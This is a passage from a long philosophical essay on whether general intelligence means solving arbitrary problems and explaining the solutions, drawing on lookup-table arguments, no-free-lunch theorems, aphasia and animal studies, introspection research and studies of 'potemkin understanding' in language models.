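However, some tables are small enough to build. Chollet describes one that responds to each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game but could hardly deal with anything different. So the reply about size works only for problems that differ substantially from anything in the table. Open mathematical problems are therefore a good test. For example, nobody could have stored a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, because nobody had one.

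### Would explanations expose the table?

Requiring explanations doesn't rule out Maudlin's machine. If a table can contain every answer, it can also contain an explanation of each answer and a response to any follow-up question. The table would have an entry for each change Turing's examiner made to the line about the summer's day. As long as any helpful explanation will do, the solve-and-explain definition is open to the same objection as the performance definition.

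Explanations could still be useful evidence about real systems, because they are harder to get right by luck. Someone who guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, but will almost never guess a correct five-step argument. A defender of performance definitions can get the same benefit by setting harder tasks, such as asking for a full proof, or by asking more questions, since the chance of guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 1,024.

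The requirement does exclude the table if explanations have to be faithful. If the machine prints a careful argument for its answer, that argument may reflect how the person who wrote the entry was thinking, but it doesn't describe what the machine did. A faithful account would be "I found your question in the table and copied out the answer", which doesn't show why the answer is right.

There are other ways to exclude the table, though. Maudlin considers how a system produces its answers and doesn't ask it to explain them. In Chollet's terms, the table has no intelligence because its makers supplied all its skill and it acquired none. If we can inspect a system's workings or its history, we don't need the system to describe them. A faithful explanation would be most valuable when we can't inspect them, but that is also when its faithfulness is hardest to check.

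## Can any mind solve arbitrary problems?

Nothing can solve every possible problem, so a definition of intelligence as solving arbitrary problems and explaining the solutions needs a narrower meaning of "arbitrary". It is less clear whether a narrower meaning can still distinguish general intelligence from skill at a fixed set of tasks.

### Problems that nobody can solve

No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved a version of this in 1936. Suppose a program called Checker could do it. We could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Checker predicts it will stop and stops if Checker predicts it will run forever. Checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. People can settle many individual cases, but nobody has a method that settles them all.

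Other problems have a simple solution that takes too long to carry out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the method, but 64 discs need at least $2^{64}-1$ moves. At one move per second, that takes about 585 billion years, over 40 times the age of the universe. Someone can therefore explain the solution without being able to carry it out.

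Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "universal problem solving" is either impossible or an empty phrase. An unrestricted range of problems includes some that no program can solve. If we restrict the range to problems a system could solve, he argues, calling the system universal means only that it is good at the problems on the list. He is right about unrestricted ranges, but a restricted range can still be demanding. For example, nobody could master "any board game whose rules fit on one page" by preparing for each game separately.

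### Two closed boxes

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a deeper reason why no general problem solver can exist. According to the theorem, all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem of a given size. The smallest interesting case has two closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1, which gives four possible worlds. The task is to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible.

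| Left box | Right box | Boxes opened, starting on the left | Boxes opened, starting on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 (no 1 to find) | 2 (no 1 to find) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Starting on the left saves a step in one world and wastes a step in another. The searcher also learns nothing useful along the way. A 0 in the left box rules out two worlds, but the right box is still as likely to hold a 0 as a 1. The same is true with a thousand boxes. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that, averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for low ground does no better by walking downhill than uphill.

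The "no free lunch" theorem depends on strong assumptions. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that it covers methods that learn about a problem only by sampling it, so it doesn't apply to someone who can also read a description of the problem. The theorem also gives equal weight to every possible arrangement of heights in a landscape, and nearly all of these have no pattern. The height of one point has no connection with the height of the next, so walking downhill doesn't help find the lowest point.

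Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when all methods perform equally well over a set of problems. Every rearrangement of a problem's values must also be in the set, and all the problems must be equally likely. They extend the result to unequal probabilities, as long as rearrangements of the same values remain equally likely. With two boxes that each hold a 0 or a 1, the only requirement is that 0-and-1 be as likely as 1-and-0. If a single 1 is usually on the left, a method that looks there first does better.

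A regularity can help with one task but not another. If the boxes match 90% of the time, and the two worlds where they differ are equally likely, it doesn't matter which box a searcher opens first. But someone who has looked into one box can correctly guess what is in the other nine times in ten.

Wolpert doesn't think all problems are equally likely in reality. But he warns that it isn't enough to reply that the world has regularities, because a method does well only if those regularities suit it.

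*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that evolution and experience alone can't teach us which regularities to expect. In their example, creatures respond to each number from 0 to 18 with a number from the same range. A creature survives the day only if it gives back the number it received. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population started with equally many of every possible creature, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day, because their responses to those three numbers have no connection with their other responses. The survivors do better if creatures with simple rules, such as "repeat the number", were more common from the start.

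Every learner needs some initial bias, and we can imagine worlds in which that bias would make it fail. This limits generality but doesn't make it impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have biases that suit it. McDermott likewise rejects the common idea that a method has to specialise in one domain to do well. General-purpose methods may already be specialised for structured problems, rather than for a domain such as chess or medicine.

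### How much each problem should count

A measure of generality has to give some problems more weight than others, because very different solvers would score the same if all possible problems counted equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods outperform others when simpler problems get more weight, although computers can only approximate the best methods.

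Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments in this way, but an environment's simplicity depends on which computer serves as the reference machine. In the earlier example with two boxes of buttons, Learner beat Alternator when the steady box took 3 bits to describe and the switching box took 5. If the steady box took 7 bits and the switching box 3 on another reference machine, Alternator would score about 0.129 and Learner about 0.120. Their ranking would reverse although neither agent had changed.

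Switching from one reference machine to another changes the length of an environment's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters for very long descriptions, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter himself, accept that simplicity depends on the language of description. With a suitable language, any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. They propose to judge simplicity from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to identify it. This makes sense for prediction, since a learner should use what it knows. But if we compared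 the intelligence of different beings this way, the result would depend on whose information we started from.

### Generality without a comparison group

Psychologists usually study general intelligence by testing many people and noting that those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. This correlation describes a population, but it doesn't show how general any one person's intelligence is. It is also hard to apply to AI, because anyone can change the population by adding a thousand copies of one program.

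Another approach needs only a single agent and a scale of difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Then

$$\Psi=\int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad H=\frac{1}{\Psi}\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Psi\,(2H-\Psi)}}$$

where $\Psi$ is the agent's capability, $H$ is the average difficulty of the problems it solves, and $\Gamma$ is its generality. An agent is perfectly general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond. Here are three invented agents, tested on problems with difficulties from 0 to 4.

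| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plodder | Everything up to 2, nothing harder | 2 | 1 | Infinite |
| Dabbler | Half the problems at every level | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Prodigy | Nothing up to 2, everything harder | 2 | 3 | 0.35 |

All three have the same capability, but only Plodder is predictable. If it can solve one problem, it can solve every easier one.

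Capability and generality also differ in real agents. On a test of completing letter series, two computer programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most people, because they failed on easy series with other kinds of pattern. Among 496 people who took a maze test, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03).

This measure gives "wide range" a meaning without requiring anyone to solve every problem or assign each one a weight. But it needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can change the results. When researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, they tried two scales. One scored a flower as hard if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the other counted the yes-or-no questions needed to classify the flower. A neural network was the most capable program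 on one scale, and a much simpler linear method was on the other. Someone also has to choose which problems to include, because a chess program could count as perfectly general on a test made up entirely of chess problems.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any choice of weights is arbitrary. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but think there are far too many of both to combine into one score. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different number.

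They call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't, and they expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such mistakes don't show a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that we lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in humans.

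This is a good argument against a single scale, but some comparisons don't need one. If one system does at least as well as another on every problem and better on some, it ranks higher however we weight the problems. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives an example. A version of the method behind AlphaGo also learned to play chess better than any earlier program and did well at Atari video games, while Deep Blue could play only chess. So the newer method is more general however we weight these games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

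Two systems with different strengths are harder to rank, because we have to say which problems matter. The solve-and-explain definition doesn't require us to rank systems on a scale, but it does require us to separate those that are generally intelligent from those that aren't, and to do that we also have to say which problems matter.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are specialised and only imagine that they are general. He had also called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't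 search through moves fast enough or remember enough of them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

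LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a fair reply to the argument about Turing machines. That argument and Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers share a gap, because a brain that could run any program may not be running one that can learn everything.

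However, the small share of possible problems we can solve proves very little. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern and can be solved only with a list of the answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* cites a standard result which implies that, among strings of 0s and 1s of any given length, at most 1 in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. No mind could do better than we do on patternless problems, so failing at them doesn't make us specialists. Chess is better evidence for LeCun's view, because it has plenty of structure and machines use that structure far better than we do.

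Hassabis's point about inventing chess is more convincing than his point about Turing machines, because it concerns what people have done. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that humans, in machines they designed, have flown faster than peregrine falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales. People also wrote the programs that beat them at chess. So whether humans are bad at chess depends on whether we count the tools they make.

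Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people are remarkably adaptable, but they reject calling this adaptability general. They would replace the goal of AGI with AI that can quickly learn any important task, whether or not humans can do it. Much of this dispute is about the word "general", since Hassabis doesn't claim that people can solve every problem in practice.

They also argue that truly general AI isn't feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem and limited resources. The theorem shows this only if every possible problem counts equally, an assumption that Legg and Hutter, for example, avoid. The argument about resources is better. A system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry has to divide its resources, while a specialist can use them all on one task. But this shows only that specialists may do better in their own fields. A family doctor who is worse at heart surgery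 than a heart surgeon can still treat a wider range of illnesses.

### Problems that don't come ready-made

Many problems have to be defined before anyone can start solving them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that AI has succeeded at well-structured problems such as chess, which have a clear test for success, a set of possible states and a set of allowed moves. Protecting Venice from the effects of climate change is not well structured, because people first have to decide what problem they are trying to solve. They could install flood barriers, raise the city or cut carbon emissions. Roitblat argues that humans have usually turned such problems into well-structured ones before a computer is used to solve them.

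He also discusses insight problems, where the solver needs a new way of looking at the problem. For example, if two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, with each domino covering two neighbouring squares? Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. This insight is also an explanation, because it shows why the task is impossible and settles the question for larger boards, where a computer that had tried every arrangement on the first board would have to start again.

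Roitblat wrote in 2025 that AI models could report insights people had already published but couldn't solve insight problems with no known answer. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture shows that they can now solve such problems. But a mathematical conjecture is well-structured in one important way, because anyone with the right training can check a proposed proof. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI models can solve problems like protecting Venice.

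Roitblat says nobody can determine definitively whether a solution to those problems has worked. This is a problem for performance definitions, which require some way to recognise success. The city can't wait for a century of floods before choosing a plan, so people have to judge the plans largely by the reasons behind them. In such cases, we rely partly on the explanation to decide whether someone has solved the problem, although a persuasive justification might mislead us.

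### Ants, colour vision and improvisation

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence solves the particular problems it evolved or was designed to solve, while improvisational intelligence works out solutions to new ones. Desert ants, for example, use dedicated intelligence to walk straight home after wandering in search of food, often across ground with no landmarks.

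Human colour vision is dedicated too. It makes a banana look yellow at noon and at sunset, although the light at sunset is much redder. But under the sodium lamps in some car parks, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown, because our ancestors never encountered such light. Drivers who can't recognise their cars by colour can still improvise by checking the number plates.

Cosmides and Tooby believe that people have both kinds of intelligence but rely mostly on dedicated programs. They compare the mind to the body, where the heart pumps blood, the liver removes poisons, and neither can do the other's job. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how specialised the mind is. They also find improvisation deeply puzzling, and suggest that it may come from many specialised programs working together, with other machinery controlling how they share information.

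If they are right, a mind can have specialised parts without being specialised as a whole. LeCun's claim that humans are specialised would then need evidence about what people can and can't learn to do, not just about how the brain evolved. A definition of general intelligence also doesn't have to say how a mind achieves its breadth.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

Reading "arbitrary" as any problem that people can pose hardly helps, because people can ask for a method that tells whether any given program will stop, or for someone to finish moving the 64 discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

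"Arbitrary problems" could also mean any problems whose solutions a group can teach. A general solver could then learn whatever the people around it can explain. This reading rules out impossible problems and fits the way people acquire most of their skills. But it would include a perfect pupil who never solved anything new and exclude someone who made great discoveries alone but learned badly from others. It would also make it harder for a group's members to count as intelligent the more the group knew. Learning from others is a useful test of whether a mind can understand explanations, but it isn't a good way to define "arbitrary".

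"Arbitrary" is best read as meaning that nobody fixed the problems in advance, which is close to improvisational intelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* compares two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way to places she had no plans to visit. Deep Blue is like Alice, whereas most people can learn a new board game from its rules, even if they play it badly.

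Even if nobody fixes the problems in advance, they have to come from some range, and a claim of general intelligence means little until we know the range and how much time the solver gets. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of problems can make a system no longer count as an AGI. This isn't very worrying if the change only replaces a few problems. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the problems can lower the average by at most 0.01, so only a system close to the threshold for AGI would lose its status. It is more worrying if every problem changes slightly, since image classifiers can fail on altered pictures that look the same to us. A good tester would therefore choose the problems after the system was finished and include small variations on ones it had already solved, much as Turing's examiner did with the summer's day.

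## Do people and animals solve problems they cannot explain?

A being might handle problems that nobody fixed in advance well but be unable to explain its solutions. Under the strict reading of the solve-and-explain definition, it would lack general intelligence, so one clear case would refute that reading. Skilled people, people who have lost their language, and animals could provide such cases.

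### Chess players, cyclists and a fire lieutenant

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something doesn't depend on knowing rules for doing it. A boy could learn chess by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they reject. He would then know how to play without being able to state the rules. Knowing rules isn't enough for skill either. In a 1945 lecture, he imagined a clever player who teaches a stupid one every maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but still plays stupidly.

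Ryle also argued that acting intelligently can't always begin with consulting a rule. People can choose a rule well or badly, and if choosing well meant first consulting another rule, that rule would also have to be chosen well, so nobody could ever start. This argument is convincing about what happens before an action, but the solve-and-explain definition allows people to explain afterwards. The boy could probably work out the rules of chess by thinking about which moves he would refuse to make.

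Some skills are hard to put into words even after we have used them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called what we know but can't tell "tacit knowledge". For example, cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling. According to Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the sharpness of the turn for a given tilt has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach a beginner to balance, because there is no time to calculate while riding.

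Expert judgement can also be tacit, and it is closer than riding a bicycle to what most people mean by solving a problem. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant who suddenly ordered his crew out while they were spraying water on a kitchen fire. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception. When Klein questioned him, he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and that the water had done little. He had solved an unfamiliar problem and explained it wrongly, but with help he could explain it much better.

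The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. In their view, a cyclist knows that a particular way of riding is a way to stay upright. She may be unable to describe it except by riding and saying "like this". In that case, she can explain her skill only if showing counts as explaining.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

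Strokes and other brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of language that in severe cases leaves people barely able to speak or follow a sentence. The New York Times (2024) reported that people with aphasia can still do algebra and play chess. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many such cases, including some people with severe aphasia who can still reason about causes, find their way around and work out what somebody else believes. Similarly, in brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to language are largely inactive while people do mathematics or read computer code.

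Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic in two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., because it seems the kind of thinking most likely to need language. Both men had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". They saw a list of numbers and a second list made from it by a hidden rule, such as reversing the order or adding 2 to every number, and then had to write the second list for new examples. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither result differed significantly from those of healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of completing visual patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

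Two people is a small sample, but few people have aphasia this severe, and milder cases would be weaker evidence because the patients might be reasoning with the language they had left. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, even S.A. could write the names of 24 out of 60 pictured items, although he couldn't say any of the names in a spoken test. His results therefore show more clearly that logic doesn't need grammar than that it doesn't need words.

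Other researchers have found that aphasia and poor reasoning often go together. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia to 23 without it. When asked to arrange pictures to tell a story, the patients with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. When asked to spot what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning, they scored 49% and 69%. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and injury size, only the gap on the story task was statistically significant. They concluded that language supports complex reasoning, possibly because people talk to themselves silently while they think.

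The contrast between the two tasks is weaker than it seems, because the gap was large on both. Of the 37 patients with aphasia, 7 scored in the seriously impaired range on the task that needs less reasoning, compared with 5 on the story task. Kean and colleagues also point out that a stroke can easily damage both the brain's language areas and nearby areas that do other things. Averages also hide big differences between patients. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe form. Some performed almost normally on nonverbal tests of memory, attention and intelligence, while others were severely impaired.

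A few exceptional patients matter more to the strict reading than the average patient does. The general tendency that Baldo and colleagues found matters more to the evidence reading, but if it arises because certain parts of the brain lie next to each other, we can learn little from it about intelligence.

These patients had used language for decades before their injuries, so Brandom, who thinks that having concepts requires taking part in giving and asking for reasons, could say that they were relying on what they had already learned. People who grew up without language are a better test, and the evidence about them is mixed. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with little or no exposure to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that they can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. But Baldo and colleagues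 describe a deaf woman, "Chelsea", who had no language until she got hearing aids at 32. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial ability but much worse on tests that required reasoning. Her case is hard to interpret because people who miss out on language also miss out on most of what others could have taught them.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, the linguist Watumull (2024) rejects the view that language is mainly for communication, arguing that it creates thoughts, mostly for communicating with oneself. He also objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language", "thought" or "communication". By "language" he means an abstract system in the mind that builds complex structures out of simpler ones. Someone could have that system and be unable to speak, so even if thinking depends on it, as he claims, a person could think without being able to tell anyone anything.

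However, people who lose language can still have other ways of explaining. When the researchers asked G.S. to illustrate the rules he had found, he drew diagrams, including one for reversing the numbers. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that the patients also used gestures. A person who understood one of these diagrams could apply the rule to a new list. So the study refutes the idea that general intelligence requires explaining in words, but not the idea that it requires some way of explaining.

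### Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees

Animals are better candidates for problem solvers that can't explain their solutions, because nobody has found one that can convey why a solution works. But some animal behaviour that looks clever is inflexible. A digger wasp goes through a series of steps to measure a hole before putting a larva in it, and if interrupted, it has to start again from the beginning. To look for more flexible abilities, researchers have tested whether animals that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, as people do. In people, a single common factor, called *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores.

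*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews similar studies of animals. In mice, a common factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation across tasks such as navigating a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. Mice that scored high on this factor were also better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. Researchers also found a common factor in 22 tamarin monkeys given 11 tasks and in 99 chimpanzees given 13. The chimpanzee results were much the same when researchers retested most of the animals two years later.

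An earlier analysis of 106 chimpanzees didn't find this factor, but it didn't find one in 105 two-year-old children either. The tests may have been unsuitable, or the factor may appear later in development. The second possibility would fit a theory in which separate abilities strengthen one another as an individual grows up, and so become correlated without a single general ability behind them. Burkart and colleagues think the case for general intelligence is stronger in rodents than in primates, because few primate studies have checked whether animals that score high also reason better.

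They also warn that a skill can look like a built-in specialism when the animal has learned it and practised it until it became automatic. For instance, chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland compared species instead of individuals. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added published records of deception. They corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. Across 62 species, those that showed more of one kind of behaviour tended to show more of the other four, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Species that scored high on this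 factor also tended to do better in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

Learning from others was one of the behaviours most closely tied to this common factor. That supports a link between intelligence and social life, but not between intelligence and explaining, because an animal can learn from others by watching them. Species that live in larger groups didn't score higher, which doesn't fit well with Humphrey's theory that primates evolved their intelligence to deal with one another. But Reader and colleagues accept that group size is a crude measure of how complicated an animal's social life is.

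These studies suggest that animals can solve some problems flexibly without explaining them, but they don't show how wide a range of problems animals can solve. A common factor would still appear in a population of mice that were all bad at nearly everything, as long as some were consistently less bad than others. Reader and colleagues also note that human intelligence may depend heavily on language or some other uniquely human ability. A defender of the solve-and-explain definition could add that the one species that explains its solutions also solves by far the widest range of problems. But humans are unusual in many other ways, including the size of their brains and the length of their childhoods, and we can't tell from one species which of these features made the difference.

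### Right answer, wrong story

Even people who can explain their solutions are often wrong about how they found them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects such as poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but after each one Maier told them to do it a different way.

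The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Most people couldn't think of this. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who was wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. They then typically started making a pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had got the idea, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees.

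Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people mentioned the moving cord. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord beforehand, a hint he had found useless. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord hadn't. So even those who correctly credited the moving cord may only have been naming a likely cause. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people guess what would plausibly have led to their answers rather than observing how they reached them, and that these guesses are right when the true cause is also an obvious one.

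This conclusion may be too strong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) discusses another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, in which shoppers tended to choose the stockings furthest to the right and never mentioned their position. The paper argues that people can be aware of making a decision without knowing what caused it, and that critics of introspection have confused the two. Similarly, the professor may really have pictured monkeys and been wrong only about what prompted the image.

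Either way, anyone who used the pendulum could explain why it worked. The weight keeps the cord swinging, and the swing brings it within reach. A listener could use that idea on other problems. But people couldn't accurately explain how they had found it. Nisbett and Wilson also quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had an important idea as he stepped onto an omnibus, although nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. A proof can show other mathematicians why such an idea is right without showing how anyone thought of it.

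A definition that required faithful explanations would therefore exclude a lot of human problem-solving. It could instead require only that people report the steps they were aware of, but in Maier's experiment those reports would leave out the hint that helped them solve the problem. It would also be inconsistent to deny that AI systems are intelligent because their explanations don't match how they reached their answers, but excuse people for the same failing.

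### How does a zip work?

People also overestimate what they can explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then asked them to explain step by step how some of the devices work, and to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and many people were surprised at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain one thing can also show people that they overestimate their understanding of unrelated things.

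Rozenblit and Keil found that people were much less overconfident about their knowledge of procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. So people seem to judge fairly well whether they can explain how to do something, but much less well whether they can explain why it works.

People who use a zip haven't solved the problem its inventor solved, so they aren't examples of solvers who can't explain. But the illusion does show that feeling you understand a device is poor evidence that you do. Asking someone to explain the device is a much better test, which supports the evidence reading, on which explaining is a sign of intelligence. Still, success at explaining is better evidence of intelligence than failure is of its absence, since the fire lieutenant judged the fire correctly but failed to explain how.

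### Can the explaining half be saved?

A defender could say that the definition describes a species and not each of its members, in the way that dogs have four legs although some have three. Humans would then meet the definition even though infants, inarticulate experts and people with aphasia may be unable to explain their solutions. But this kind of definition wouldn't tell us whether a particular being is generally intelligent, just as it doesn't follow from "dogs have four legs" that a particular dog does. If we judged individuals by their species, a brilliant octopus that could explain its solutions would fail because other octopuses couldn't. It is also unclear what an AI system's species would be.

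A better reply is that explaining doesn't require words. G.S. could draw a rule, and a cyclist can show a beginner what to do. If the point of explaining is to transfer knowledge, it shouldn't matter whether someone uses speech, a diagram or a demonstration. The difficulty is deciding which kinds of knowledge transfer count. Adult meerkats give dead scorpions to young pups and live ones to older pups, which helps them learn to handle dangerous prey. In 2006, the biologists Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported that adults respond to the sound of the pups' begging calls. When the researchers played recordings of older pups, the adults brought more live prey to young ones. The pups gain knowledge this way, but it would be strange to call it explaining, because the adults don't seem to keep track of what the pups know.

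A defender of the definition could exclude meerkats by requiring the explainer to respond to what a recipient doesn't understand, as the candidate in Turing's oral examination did. G.S. might meet this requirement with more drawings, but many skilled people would fail it. The cyclist can demonstrate riding repeatedly and still be unable to answer a beginner who asks what he is doing wrong.

The highest-grade reading avoids all these counterexamples, since under it solvers who can't explain their solutions miss only the top grade, and the experiments on group discussion give that ranking some support. But someone could drop a grade without getting any worse at solving problems. If G.S. lost the ability to draw and gesture, he would drop a grade even if he could still find 39 rules out of 40. Fedorenko told Michalowski that difficulties with language "are not indicative of how smart or capable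 someone is". If that is right, the top grade measures how much a person's intelligence can help others rather than how intelligent the person is.

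## Can AI systems explain what they solve?

Klein's fire lieutenant made the right decision but explained it wrongly. AI systems can fail in the same way, and language models can also explain something correctly and then get it wrong in practice. Other systems can't explain anything, so people have to work out what the systems have learned.

### A correct definition and a bad poem

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain this scheme, it did so clearly and correctly. It then failed to write in the scheme because the words it chose didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

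Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They argue that an exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define haiku wrongly and get every haiku wrong in the same way. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can recognise and write haiku.

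Let $f$ be the way a person or model sorts statements and examples into right and wrong, and let $f^*$ be the correct way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that if any human's $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on $S$, it agrees with $f^*$ everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differs from $f^*$ elsewhere. Exams made for people are valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

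To find out whether they do, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples, for instance by judging whether two words were a slant rhyme. They generated examples that met certain conditions, such as a game with a set number of players in which one strategy is always best. They also edited examples, for instance by completing a haiku.

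For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is double the share of examples that the models misclassified, which was a little over a quarter. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean "no better than guessing", since guessing gets half of the classification questions right.

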